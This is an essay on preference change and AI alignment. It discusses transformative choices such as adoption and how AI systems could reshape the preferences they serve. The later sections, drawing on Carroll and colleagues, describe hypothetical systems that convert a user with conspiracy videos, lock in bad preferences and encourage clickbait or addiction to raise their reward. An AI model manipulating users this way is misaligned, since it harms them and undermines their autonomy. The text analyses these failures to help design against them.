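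Ines might foresee three things: that her preferences will change, which way they will change, and what her new life will be like. Her friends' histories give her decent evidence about the first two. Someone who emigrates to a country she has barely read about may know only that she will change. Giang, who wants to value joking a little more, can foresee all three. He is already quite witty and knows he could join in his friends' jokes and enjoy it.

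Paul thinks the missing knowledge matters because of what decision theory requires. A rational person should give each possible outcome a value, multiply it by the outcome's probability, add up the results for each option and choose the option with the highest total. Much of the value of being a parent lies in what it is like to live that life. If Ines can't know this beforehand, she can't give parenthood a value, so she can't use the calculation to choose between adopting and staying child-free.

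Other philosophers reply that she can learn how good an experience would be without learning what it is like. Someone who has never broken a leg can be confident that she would hate it, because people who have broken one say they hated it. Mathony and Messerli compared how well people predict their own happiness after transformative and ordinary experiences, and found about the same rate of error for both. This makes parenthood look less special than Paul suggests. But Ines may care about more than how happy she would be, and the result may partly mean that people are bad at predicting ordinary experiences too.

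Paul's own solution is for Ines to ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become. She can answer that now, and an assistant could act on her answer without forecasting anything. Curiosity is a good enough reason to try durian, since a nasty taste soon passes. It is a much weaker reason to adopt a child, and Ines could be very curious about parenthood while having strong grounds to think she would be bad at it.

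### A preference that stays the same

One response is to deny that Ines's deepest preferences would change. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who prefers a rollercoaster to a vintage steam train at twenty, but prefers the train at ninety. She may want whatever gives her more physical pleasure at both ages, but her body has changed, so at ninety the rollercoaster makes her feel sick and faint.

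This works well when it applies, as in another of Pettigrew's cases. Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month in return for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably wouldn't at ninety. An assistant that knew he wanted the trip for the thrills could decline the offer for him, and neither the young Erik nor the old one would have grounds to complain.

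Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* distinguishes limited from extended preferences. A person's limited preferences rank the situations she could be in, assuming that she goes on valuing things in the same way. Her extended preferences also rank different ways of valuing things, for example whether she would rather be a poor artist who loves art or a rich banker who loves banking. Erik's case is easy because, although his limited preferences change, his extended preferences stay the same if he cares only about enjoyment, so they can settle the matter.

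A deeper preference that could play this role for Ines is hard to find. She wants to care for people now and would still want to as a parent, but that preference supports both the evening club and the child. To settle her choice, the deeper preference would have to fix how much time with a child is worth a given amount of time with her friends, and she expects exactly that trade-off to change.

Ines could instead ask which preferences she would prefer to have, an answer Pettigrew credits to Ullmann-Margalit. It makes sense of Giang's wish to be less serious. People also care which values they have. Voorhoeve points out that a good friend wants her friend to do well and also wants to go on caring whether she does. Someone who ranked her possible preferences only by how easy they were to satisfy couldn't be committed to anyone or anything.

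But second-order preferences often change along with first-order ones. Ines now prefers being someone who puts her friends and the club first. If she adopts, she will probably be glad to be someone who puts her child first. Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring like his friends with children. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had feared, and was happy about it. His second-order preferences after having the child were the opposite of those he had before, so someone still has to choose between them.

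The economist David George, whose *Preference Pollution* (2001) argues that markets give people desires they would rather not have, replies that second-order preferences usually don't change along with first-order ones. This seems right about many everyday changes. Someone who starts smoking at parties usually still wishes she didn't want cigarettes. In such cases a system has a standard that the person accepts both before and after the change, however quickly it happened.

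But George's reply could be true of most preference changes and still not help Ines. Becoming a parent changes a person's idea of a good life, which partly determines what she thinks of her own desires. An assistant would therefore need evidence about the kind of change Ines faces. If most people who became parents said they still wished they cared as much about their friends as before, the assistant would have some reason to trust her present second-order preference. If they said they were glad to have changed, it would need a different reason to trust that preference.

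### Adding up the selves

Pettigrew answers by treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. When Ines decides, she decides for all of them, much as a government decides for citizens who disagree. She should therefore base her decision on a weighted average of what each self values.

Pettigrew illustrates this with two kinds of prospective parent. Ines is the first kind. The second, whom we can call Tess, already values both lives highly and slightly prefers being a parent. If she adopts, she will come to think little of her life as a parent and even less of the life she gave up. The numbers show how much each self values each life:

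| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Ines now | 12 | 8 |
| Ines after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Tess now | 120 | 128 |
| Tess after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Each option's score for Ines or Tess is a weighted average of its value to the selves who would exist if she chose it. If we ignore past selves and give the self after adoption weight *w*, adopting scores (1 − *w*) × its value to her now + *w* × its value to her afterwards. Staying child-free would leave her values as they are now, so it scores 12 for Ines and 120 for Tess, whatever the weight.

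Pettigrew supposes that the present self gets three times the weight of the future one, so *w* is 25%. Ines's score for adopting is then ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. The result is different if she gives her future self only 2%:

| Weight on the self after adoption | Ines adopts | Ines stays child-free | Tess adopts | Tess stays child-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 38 | 12 | 99 | 120 |
| 2% | 10.4 | 12 | 125.7 | 120 |

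With the first weighting, Ines should adopt and Tess should stay child-free, though each now prefers the opposite. With the second, both should do what they now prefer. The recommendation changes when *w* is one thirtieth (about 3.3%) for Ines and about 6.9% for Tess.

Pettigrew leaves people a lot of freedom to set the weights. Ines has to give her future self some weight, unless she finds that self's values morally abhorrent. She should give more to a self whom the decision will affect disproportionately, or to a past self who made sacrifices for her. She may, but doesn't have to, give less weight to a future self in whom she doesn't recognize herself. So two people with the same values and forecasts could reasonably make opposite choices. A system therefore can't work out the answer from Ines's preferences alone, though that isn't necessarily a fault in the theory.

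The sums also assume that one unit of value means the same to each self. If we divided the parent's two numbers by ten, to get 0.4 and 12.8, the parent would still prefer parenthood and make the same choices, even between gambles. But Ines's score for adopting would fall from 38 to 9.2, so she should stay child-free. We can't tell from the future Ines's ranking of her options which scale is right.

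Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) avoids the problem of weights. He considers someone who would prefer to be single if she married, and would prefer to be married if she stayed single. In a similar case from Pettigrew, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would wish she hadn't written it, but if she doesn't write it, she'll wish she had. In both cases the person will prefer whichever option she didn't choose, so trying to avoid regret is no use.

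Bykvist argues that when someone decides what to do for her own sake, she should compare how she would feel about each life while leading it, and ignore how she would feel about a life she isn't leading. On this view, Ines should compare 128 with 12 and adopt, while Tess should compare 12 with 120 and not adopt. Pettigrew gets the same answers with the first weighting, but Bykvist's comparison doesn't use the 8 that Ines now gives to parenthood.

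To show what goes wrong if we ignore that present judgement, Voorhoeve imagines a struggling artist who could become a successful banker, but only by acquiring a banker's preferences. On a scale from 0 for the worst life to 1 for the best, the artist scores his own life at 0.8. This means he would swap it for a gamble between the best life and the worst only if the chance of the best were above 80%. He scores life as a successful banker with a banker's values at 0.3, but once he had those values, he would score it at 1.

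If we judge each life by the preferences he would have in it, banking scores higher than art, 1 to 0.8. Helping him keep his love of art would then count for less than helping him lose it, just because a banker's preferences are easier for him to satisfy. If we judge both lives by his present preferences, art scores higher, 0.8 to 0.3. But if he then becomes a banker and is content, we'll still be judging his life by values he no longer holds.

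Voorhoeve thinks compromises have both faults. Suppose we weighted the artist's preferences by how long he had held them, and he had spent thirty years as an artist and then ten as a banker. Evening classes in art appreciation would count as good for him even if he now saw no value in them. Pettigrew doesn't weight selves by time alone, so he could avoid this result, but he would still have to say how much a past self's love of art should count against a present self's indifference.

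Voorhoeve would measure welfare by a list of goods that people with very different values can recognize, such as health, leisure, wealth, family and friends, and success in one's main projects. The list also includes whatever helps people keep or develop the values they want to have. He proposes it as a public standard for questions of justice, so it doesn't need to determine which life Ines should choose. An assistant could use it to look after her health and savings while she decides, but it would help much less with the decision itself, because both of her possible lives do well on the list.

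### Glad that she did it

Under Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" test, Ines's later self would decide whether it was right to influence her. The test suits ordinary nudges, such as Pettigrew's example of a library cafeteria that lists healthy dishes first because people tend to choose what they see first. Most customers already want a long and healthy life, and the menu helps them act on that desire. In his version of the test, we imagine that the customers have all the relevant evidence, plenty of time and no irrational biases, and we ask them afterwards whether they are glad of the nudge.

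Paul and Sunstein pointed out that the test fails for transformative experiences. Pettigrew gives the example of a man whose government covertly pressured him into adopting a child, and who was later grateful. More time and evidence beforehand would not have changed his answer, because he was not making a mistake.

People's later endorsement of a choice can also be misleading when nobody has manipulated them. Pettigrew adapts a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman in which Deborah has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, the virus will very probably cause her child to develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. She knows that if she doesn't wait, she will love her child and wouldn't swap that child for any other, including a healthy one conceived later. But expecting to be glad she hadn't waited is a bad reason for her to conceive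 now.

An obvious fix is to require the person's approval both before and after the change. This would stop the government, because the man was firmly against adopting beforehand. But it still gives the wrong answer about Tess, because it allows a nudge towards adoption that would move her from a life she values at 120 to one she values at 12. She slightly prefers parenthood now and still would after adopting, so she would approve both times.

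Pettigrew therefore keeps both questions but answers them with the weighted averages. With the first weighting, a nudge towards adoption now fails for Tess, because 99 is less than 120. It passes for Ines, and Pettigrew accepts that the government could legitimately nudge her to adopt, although she currently prefers not to.

This is hard to accept as a protection against manipulation. The averages compare the lives Ines could lead, and they would be the same whether the government had sent her a leaflet or spent a year blackmailing her emotionally. Pettigrew points out that we can ask people whether they are glad of the nudge as well as the choice. Someone who wants to be the author of her own life might not be glad of the nudge. But becoming a parent may change how much she cares about that, as it did for the grateful father. A rule against covert pressure has to apply to the pressure itself,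 as Christman's and Mele's historical conditions on autonomy do.

### Working towards a value

So far Ines has faced one decision, with her old values before it and her new ones after. Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), thinks people often acquire new values differently. She describes a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to value classical music more than she does. The student can't yet hear what is good about it. If she falls asleep during a symphony, she blames her listening and tries again.

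The student can't fully say why the music is worth the effort, because only someone who already appreciated it could, but she isn't taking the class just for an easy grade either. Callard calls her reason proleptic. Part of it is something she can grasp now, such as a teacher she admires or a melody she likes, and the rest stands in for a value she expects to understand later. Callard calls the process of coming to value something this way aspiration.

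Paul and Callard agree that a person can't fully grasp some values in advance. For Paul, this means Ines must decide without a crucial piece of information. Callard would say that becoming a parent takes longer than the moment of decision. Ines could spend weekends with her friends' children, talk to adoptive parents and go through the long application process. At each stage she would understand a little more of what parents value, and she could use that to decide whether to continue.

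Aspiration also gives the later preference some authority over the earlier one. The student already judges her present taste by the standard of the listener she is trying to become, so she has little reason to object if a teacher does the same. Ines, by contrast, is content as she is and isn't trying to become a parent. A system might find that she would value parenthood after a year of weekends with children, but that wouldn't show that she aspires to it.

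This shows that gradual change can be legitimate even when the person couldn't have foreseen exactly where it would lead, but not that legitimate change has to be gradual. The steps matter because she takes each one for a reason she partly understands, and can stop if the reason turns out to be bad. Slowness alone doesn't ensure that she has such reasons or that she can stop. People who drift, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, also change by small steps, but may never have had a reason for any of them. A cult could also lead a recruit through a carefully graded series of classes, and she might sincerely aspire to the wisdom its leaders claimed to have.

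Abrupt change can also be legitimate. Pettigrew mentions people whose values change after a serious diagnosis or after reading a profound book. A diagnosis may give a person excellent reasons to see her life differently, and nobody has imposed her new values on her. If Ines adopted after careful thought and found on the first evening that the child mattered more to her than anything else, her love would hardly be less her own because it came quickly.

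Some choices can't be broken into small steps. Looking after a friend's child for a weekend is a poor guide to being responsible for one's own child for years, and nobody should adopt on a trial basis. Aspiration can prepare Ines for the decision, but she will still have to make it without knowing everything she would learn by living with the result.

### What other people's lives can predict

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that an AI system couldn't make Ines's choice rational. She might hope that it could supply what she can't imagine, since it could learn from thousands of people who have already adopted. Villiger assumes that the AI works under ideal conditions and draws correct conclusions whenever it has the relevant data, but his main objection is that those data don't exist.

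Other people's utilities are hard to use because they have no fixed scale. If a parent gives her life a value of 90, Ines can't interpret it until she matches at least two points on the parent's scale with two on her own, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit requires two fixed points. Ratings from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked" are easier to collect, but people may use the words differently, and the gaps between the ratings may not be equal. Past choices don't help much either. People who adopted didn't know beforehand which life would be better for them, so their choice doesn't show that adopting was better.

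Villiger also considers systems that would use Ines's own data. In bioethics, Earp and colleagues proposed a "personalized patient preference predictor", which would use a patient's emails, blog posts and social media to predict what treatment she would want if she couldn't speak for herself. A similar system might detect how often Ines watched videos of babies. But to predict anything from this, it would need a generalization, such as that people who watch many of these videos tend to value parenthood, and that generalization would come from other people. The system could instead use a pattern drawn only from Ines's life, for example that she usually enjoys what she has written about warmly. That pattern would come from her own values, but it would not be about parenthood.

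According to Villiger, the system therefore has to rely on either other people's experience of parenthood or Ines's experience of something else. He is no more hopeful about a "digital twin", a chatbot that would imitate Ines as a parent. The chatbot would never have been a parent, and he sees no reason why talking to it should help more than talking to a real parent who used to be like her.

This shows only that a prediction wouldn't give Ines first-hand knowledge. It could still be useful. Doctors use the reactions of similar patients to predict how a patient will react to a drug she has never taken, and she can rationally rely on that prediction. Villiger anticipates this reply and grants, for the sake of argument, that the predictions might be accurate, but answers that they still wouldn't settle how much weight Ines should give to her present and future preferences, because that is a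 normative question. This is his strongest point, and it would hold even if the system predicted exactly how she would change.

Short of that, a system with data on many similar people could still predict a good deal. It could estimate how much less Ines would see her friends, and how likely she was to give up the club, to come to prefer being a parent, or to regret adopting. Geißler and Laude (2016) reported that about a fifth of parents regretted parenthood. An assistant would have to use this figure carefully, because most parents didn't adopt and people may not like to admit regret. People who adopt have also usually wanted a child very much, so few of them will have started out as content without one as Ines is.

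Suppose the figure is nevertheless right for her, and that she would value life as a parent at 0 instead of 128 if she regretted adopting. On average, her future self would then value it at 0.8 × 128 = 102.4. If she gave that self a weight of 25%, adopting would score 31.6, still well above 12. The weight at which her answer changes would rise only from 3.3% to 4.2%. In this example, learning about the risk of regret matters much less than deciding how much her future self should count.

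Pettigrew thinks an outsider could sometimes estimate that weight from what people say and how they have chosen before. If Ines says she doesn't recognize herself in the parent she would become, she probably gives that self very little weight. But he notes that many people have never settled how much their future selves should count, even when deciding about their pensions. If Ines hasn't settled this, there is no weight for the system to find, no matter how many other parents it has learned from.

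## Bob and the conspiracy videos: preferences changed by the system that serves them

A system that advised Ines would only have to predict how parenthood would change her, but many systems also help cause the changes they would need to predict. Suppose Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order her fast food. The assistant has to choose between her earlier and present wishes, but it may also be partly responsible for the change. If its designers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her about vegetables. Alice is then truly satisfied with a result that would have horrified her earlier self.

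Alice's case comes from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They model a system that can change the preferences it serves, and they assume it already knows what the person wants at every stage and how each action would change her. This assumption sets aside Armstrong's problem of inferring preferences from behaviour, so any difficulty that remains can't be due to the system's ignorance of what she wants or how she would change.

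### One reward function for each Bob

Their model extends the Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. At each step, the world is in some state, the system takes an action, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. A reward function scores each step, and the system looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a number of steps called the horizon.

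An ordinary decision process has one reward function, which never changes. A dynamic-reward decision process has five parts:

- a set of states of the world, *s*;
- a set of preference states, θ, that the person could be in;
- a set of actions, *a*;
- a transition rule, T(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), for the probability that the action leads to a new state of the world and a new preference state;
- a reward function for each preference state, R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), for how the person in that state would rate the step.

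Carroll and colleagues call θ a cognitive state because people's ratings depend on their beliefs and moods as well as their preferences. A person in one preference state can also rate what happens to her in another. For example, someone who is sober can have firm views about what her friends should let her do when she is drunk.

Their main example is Bob, who uses a system that can either show him conspiracy videos or do nothing. The videos turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or keep him one. If the system does nothing, he has his natural preferences at the next step. He rates each action like this:

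| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy videos |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him the videos, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while converted Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stops being one. Over three steps, never showing them is worth 30 to natural Bob and −300 to converted Bob, and always showing them is worth −300 to natural Bob and 300 to converted Bob. A decision process is normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best according to every preference state the person could reach. Bob's case is normatively ambiguous, and knowing his preferences perfectly doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

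An obvious answer is to ask Bob at each step how he likes what is happening and add up his ratings. The system then maximizes the sum of R_θₜ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), where θₜ is his preference state at time *t*. Natural Bob rates the first video −100. By the next step he has been converted, so he rates every later one 100.

| Horizon | Never show the videos | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
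| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Over a horizon of H steps, leaving Bob alone scores 10H and converting him scores 100(H − 2), so converting him scores higher whenever H is at least 3. The only penalty for changing his mind is the one bad rating he gives while he still objects.

A stronger objection from natural Bob would only postpone this. If he rated the first video at −10,000, the system would lose 10,010 points by showing it, compared with doing nothing, but gain 90 at every later step, so it would be ahead after 112 later steps. Letting natural Bob exaggerate further to protect himself wouldn't solve the problem, because converted Bob should then be allowed to exaggerate too, and each could keep answering the other with a more extreme rating. Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for cases with two preference states and an irreversible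 change. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than the system could ever achieve without it, then for a long enough horizon every optimal policy makes the change.

A short horizon isn't safe either. It rules out influence that takes many steps or is rewarded late, but some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a good rating today but makes the user distrust the recommendations tomorrow, so only a system that plans just one step ahead will choose it. However, lengthening the horizon to prevent clickbait could give the system an incentive to encourage addiction.

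### Starting from the wrong Bob

If Bob's later preferences are suspect because the system can change them, the system could judge every step by his initial preferences. Natural Bob would then be safe, because his ratings would always count against the videos.

But suppose Bob starts using the system after someone else has converted him. His initial preferences now favour the videos, so the system shows them at every step. If he recovers, perhaps because a friend talks to him, the system converts him again, even though he is now telling it to stop. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring his preferences again every few months might not help, because he'll give the same answer as long as the videos keep him converted. A therapy chatbot could do similar harm if someone starts out endorsing his own unhealthy patterns of thought and the chatbot keeps encouraging them after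 he would otherwise have begun to question them.

A system that serves someone's initial preferences can also change him in a way he'll hate. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't doing anything about it. An assistant that served this initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep pushing after he came to dislike the life. The assistant would destroy his preference by satisfying it, so no lock-in is involved.

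### Eight ways to choose

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each a different rule for what the system should maximize.

| Notion | Whose preferences count | How it fails | Does it rely on gradual or predictable change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step, for that step | It rewards the system for making her easier to please | No, but a system that predicts change well can exploit it better |
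| Final reward | Those she ends up with, for every step | It ignores all earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even with a horizon of one | No, with the same danger |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with, for every step | It can lock in a bad start or push her into a life she comes to hate | It suits preferences that hardly change at all |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had at each step without the system | It accepts whatever would have happened anyway, and can still push Derek into poetry | It needs a forecast of change without the system |
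| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | It often leaves nothing for the system to do | It needs forecasts with and without the system |
| Myopic reward | Her current ones, for the next step only | It allows clickbait and makes the system less capable | No, the system only has to track her |
| Privileged reward | Those of one chosen preference state | Someone has to choose the state, and pursuing it can still lead away from it | Only if finding the state requires extrapolation |
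| Pareto-style rule | Those of every state she could reach | It often allows only inaction | It needs to know all the preferences she could come to have |

None of the eight requires gradual change. Several require prediction, though they have to predict quite different things. Only the privileged state could be what she would want on reflection.

This rule allows for people changing on their own. Suppose that, without an assistant, there is a 70% chance that Alice would still want to eat healthily in June and a 30% chance that she would have given up. The assistant would then score June's meals by adding 0.7 times the rating she would give if she still wanted to eat healthily to 0.3 times the rating she would give if she had given up. It gains nothing by soothing her worries, because its influence doesn't affect those weights.

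The rule can also lead the system to stop showing converted Bob the videos. Left alone, he would recover after one step, so the system judges the first step by his converted preferences and the rest by his natural ones. If it plans everything at the start, it shows him one more video and then stops. But if it makes a new plan at every step, based on Bob's preferences at that point, each plan starts with another video, and Carroll and colleagues find that a converted Bob gets the videos indefinitely.

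The forecast raises harder problems. Nobody can check it directly, because it concerns a life that doesn't happen once the system is in use, though data on similar people without the system would help. The meaning of "without the system" is also unclear for a service that has to show people something. In the clickbait example, the paper uses ordinary news as the default and describes this choice as somewhat arbitrary. A natural change can also be a bad one. If Bob's friends were going to turn him into a conspiracy theorist by March, then under this approach the system should start showing him the videos in March.

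With **privileged preference states**, designers pick one preference state, θ*, and judge everything by it. For Bob they would presumably pick his natural preferences, and the rule would work. Carroll and colleagues place Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition in this group, along with methods that try to correct people's choices for bias. Lock-in isn't a problem for this rule, because θ* needn't be a state the person has ever been in.

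θ* is hard to find. One could try to infer it from what people say and do by removing their errors, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour doesn't reveal which parts are errors. One could also put the person in ideal conditions and ask her, but the philosopher Roderick Firth required an ideal observer to be omniscient, and no procedure will make Alice omniscient. In easy cases, a helper can still know what someone would want in a state they can't reach, as Fred's friend knows which box to hand him. But the model treats θ* as known. Yudkowsky gave an extrapolated wish less influence as it became harder to predict or explain, and the rule for privileged states makes no such adjustment.

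Carroll and colleagues point out that even a well-chosen θ* can lead a person away from it, as Derek's ambition does. This is a weaker objection if θ* is what Derek would want after fully understanding a poet's life, because he would then have considered his later misery. He might still choose poetry and accept the misery. The objection is stronger if θ* merely reflects his present wishes.

Developers may also privilege a preference state without meaning to. When they pool ratings from many people in many moods into one reward function, that function acts like a single privileged state, although it is an arbitrary mixture of preferences that no one has ever had.

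**The Pareto-style rule.** Instead of picking a winner, this rule lets every preference state object. Write EU_θ(π) for the total reward that someone in state θ expects from policy π. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ the person could reach.

The system must choose a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good for every θ and better for some. This extends the requirement that a person approve of a nudge both before and after it to all of that person's possible selves.

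The rule works best in cases like Taylor's. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the system could persuade them either way. After being persuaded, Taylor would prefer the chosen career, but the undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst. The rule therefore allows the system to persuade Taylor either way, but not to do nothing. Unlike Pettigrew's weighted averages, it doesn't require comparing the strength of different selves' preferences. It also doesn't restrict how quickly preferences change, so Taylor could change careers after one conversation or after two years of them.

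In Bob's case, only inaction passes the rule. Natural Bob vetoes the videos, which is the right result. Inaction is also right if he starts out converted, because it returns him to his natural self. But the rule lets any one self, including any the system could create, block something that nearly everyone would call help. A system with more ways of influencing someone may therefore be allowed to do less for them. For example, if an assistant could turn a student into a member of a sect that despised learning, that imaginary sectarian could veto help with her degree.

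Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend inaction in real settings, because inaction always passes. The second half of the rule partly answers this objection, since it rejects inaction whenever another policy is better for one of a person's possible selves and no worse for the rest. But those selves will seldom agree about anything important, so Kanwal and Tran are probably right in practice.

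Unanimity can also be a poor guide. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person's initial self rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0, while the influenced self rates them 25 and 20. Both selves would rather be left alone, but adding up real-time ratings favours influence at every step except the last, because the influenced self rates both options 20 points higher. Carroll and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust the sum and respect what the selves agree on. Tess's case suggests the opposite, because the Pareto-style rule would let a system talk her into adopting even though she would value her life far less afterwards. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the numbers measure how good her life is or only which option each self would pick, and the model doesn't specify which.

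### The same numbers for a personal trainer

Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being left alone 10 and being nudged −100. A nudge would energize her, and she would then rate being nudged 100 and being left alone −100. Once energized, she would also want the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired, knowing that she wouldn't want it at the time.

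Diana's numbers are exactly the same as Bob's, and the actions change her preferences just as the videos change his. Many people would still favor the preferences of the energized Diana and the unconverted Bob. If they are right, no rule based only on the states, transitions and rewards can get both cases right, because it must treat them alike. The example would also work with a pupil who dreads practising the violin and a teacher who gets her to love it.

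Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves something out, but doubt that anyone could fix this by getting all the relevant information out of people and into the rewards. Some of what is missing is fairly easy to name. Diana presumably signed up for a trainer and can see what it is doing, whereas Bob didn't ask to be converted, and the videos probably work by giving him false beliefs. Christman's and Mele's conditions on autonomy concern such facts about how a preference came about.

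The paper suggests an improvement that would let people rate changes in their preferences as well as the actions that cause them, which would capture part of this. Bob could then accept a change that came from good evidence and reject the same change when it came from a feed of lurid videos. This would amount to giving the system his metapreferences. But once the videos had converted Bob, he would have metapreferences too, and he might well be grateful for the feed.

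The answer about Diana is also less clear than it seems. She may be tired from working all day, and a trainer that pesters her because of what she'll think later is being paternalistic. The paper classes nudging her as hard to assess rather than as the right policy.

### Five limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran don't try to prevent influence. They regard it as natural and expected, and would have a system improve its best estimate of a person's well-being within five constraints, which they call metapreferences:

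- inner coherence: the system doesn't create too much conflict between her immediate wants, goals, identity and values;
- reflective endorsement: she doesn't end up dissatisfied with what happened;
- bounded influence: her preferences stay close enough to where they would have been under some baseline;
- epistemic integrity: the factual errors that shape her preferences don't grow;
- empowerment: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

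The test for endorsement uses the whole course of events, τ, and the person's preferences at the end, θ_T. A policy passes if D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε, where D is how dissatisfied she would be looking back and ε is a tolerance that the designers set. D is high if she would prefer a different course of events that was readily available.

Converted Bob isn't dissatisfied, so his conversion passes the test. Like the final-reward notion, the test uses only the last self's judgment, and its result depends heavily on when the horizon ends. Pettigrew's woman at her desk would endorse staying on social media if the system asked her at 1:05 pm, but reject it at 1:31. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this dependence and mention that one could require endorsement over a longer window. That would help the woman, whose preferences soon return, but not Bob if the system could keep him converted throughout the window.

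Despite its name, the constraint doesn't strictly require any reflection. Someone can be satisfied with what happened because she has never thought about it, or because nobody has told her how it happened. A stricter version would require her to look back after seeing a full account of what the system did and why. The converted Bob might still approve, but he would know how the system had changed his preferences.

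The other constraints therefore have to provide most of the protection. Requiring inner coherence would add little, because a wholehearted fanatic is perfectly coherent. It might even do harm. It would count against Callard's music student, who is in conflict with herself for months because she wants to love a symphony that sends her to sleep. It would also favor a system that soothed away the restlessness of Friedman's housewife, since that would make her more coherent.

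Epistemic integrity looks more useful for Bob. If the videos convert him by making him believe false things, the constraint forbids them, even if they work slowly and he comes to like them. But it covers only factual errors, and Kanwal and Tran deliberately exclude moral disagreement, so a feed could make someone bitter using only true stories without violating it.

### Can a speed limit stop slow manipulation?

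That leaves bounded influence. Suppose Bob's preferences lie on a scale from 0, for natural Bob, to 100, for fully converted Bob. He would stay at 0 without the system, but the system moves him up one point a month.

A true speed limit of, say, two points a month would not stop this. Bob would be fully converted in just over eight years without the system ever exceeding the limit.

Kanwal and Tran's limits do stop the slow campaign, because they cap Bob's distance from the baseline and not his speed. If the cap at any moment is 20 points, the campaign has to stop after 20 months. The other cap applies to the total of the monthly distances, which are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 after *n* months. If that cap is 300, the total reaches it after 24 months, when Bob is 24 points from the baseline, and keeping him there for another month would exceed it. So the cap on the total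 restricts how long a change lasts as well as how big it is, and over a long enough period it rules out almost any lasting change that the system causes.

A limit on the size of the change can therefore stop slow manipulation beyond a certain point, but it would also stop slow education at that point. If the baseline were a human tutor, the system could change a pupil as much as a tutor would. But choosing that baseline means deciding in advance that a tutor's influence is acceptable, and the limit can't justify that decision. Kanwal and Tran also concede that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone already heading further into addiction or violence.

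This constraint permits any shift within the limit, so a twenty-point shift caused by deception is as acceptable as one caused by good argument. Even a much smaller shift could decide whether someone who was evenly torn has a child. Bob's preferences can also keep shifting indefinitely if designers reset the baseline to his current preferences every year, just as Gandhi's could if he got a new limit after every five pills.

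Kanwal and Tran's measure also has a technical gap, because it uses the distance between average preferences. If a system is equally likely to push someone 30 points to the political left or 30 points to the right, her average position doesn't change, so the measured distance could be zero. Carroll and colleagues avoid this by comparing the full range of paths her preferences might take and how likely each path is. By their definition, any difference counts as influence, including differences the system wasn't trying to cause.

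### Legitimate change, or no change at all

If the trainer and the conspiracy feed don't differ in the speed or size of the changes they cause, they must differ in something else about the process. Nora Ammann's series of forum posts *The Value Change Problem* (2023) starts from the claims that people's values are malleable and that only some changes in them are legitimate. A powerful AI system could cause illegitimate changes, as with Bob, or prevent legitimate ones by holding people to the values they had when it arrived.

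Ammann links legitimacy to self-determination. Roughly, a change is illegitimate to the extent that the process weakens a person's ability to direct how her own values develop. This would distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, which we can't do using the reward numbers. Diana can argue with the trainer, mute it or cancel it, and being fitter doesn't make any of that harder. If the videos teach Bob to distrust everyone who might disagree with them, he loses the means of changing his mind back.

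On this account, gradual change and foresight matter only because they give a person more chances to notice a change and refuse it, provided she can still refuse when she notices. Neither is necessary. Ines's love for her adopted child would be a legitimate change even if it came suddenly, provided she had been free to decide about adopting. The standard is hard to measure, however, and is a matter of degree, since nearly every strong attachment makes some future changes of mind less likely.

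Some people on alignment forums think final values, the things a person values for their own sake, shouldn't change at all, so they would reject the search for legitimate changes in them. They argue that someone who values honesty for its own sake should, because of that value, want to make sure she keeps caring about it. On this view, apparently good changes in final values are really discoveries. The music student always valued beauty and has found out where some of it is.

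This describes many cases well, including Fred's boxes. It has trouble with Ines, who had no deeper preference that could settle her choice. Saying that her final value was always "a good life" doesn't solve the problem, because that value is so general that almost any change would count as discovering what it involves. Giang's wish to value joking more is also a problem for the objection, since he wants the change itself. And a system that protected everyone's final values as it found them would lock those values in, which would suit natural Bob but be disastrous for the converted Bob.

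### Rules for the assistant's job

We may be able to decide how an assistant should behave without first deciding which of a person's selves is right. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with the norms that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, instead of with its user's preferences. The people the system affects should negotiate and agree on those norms.

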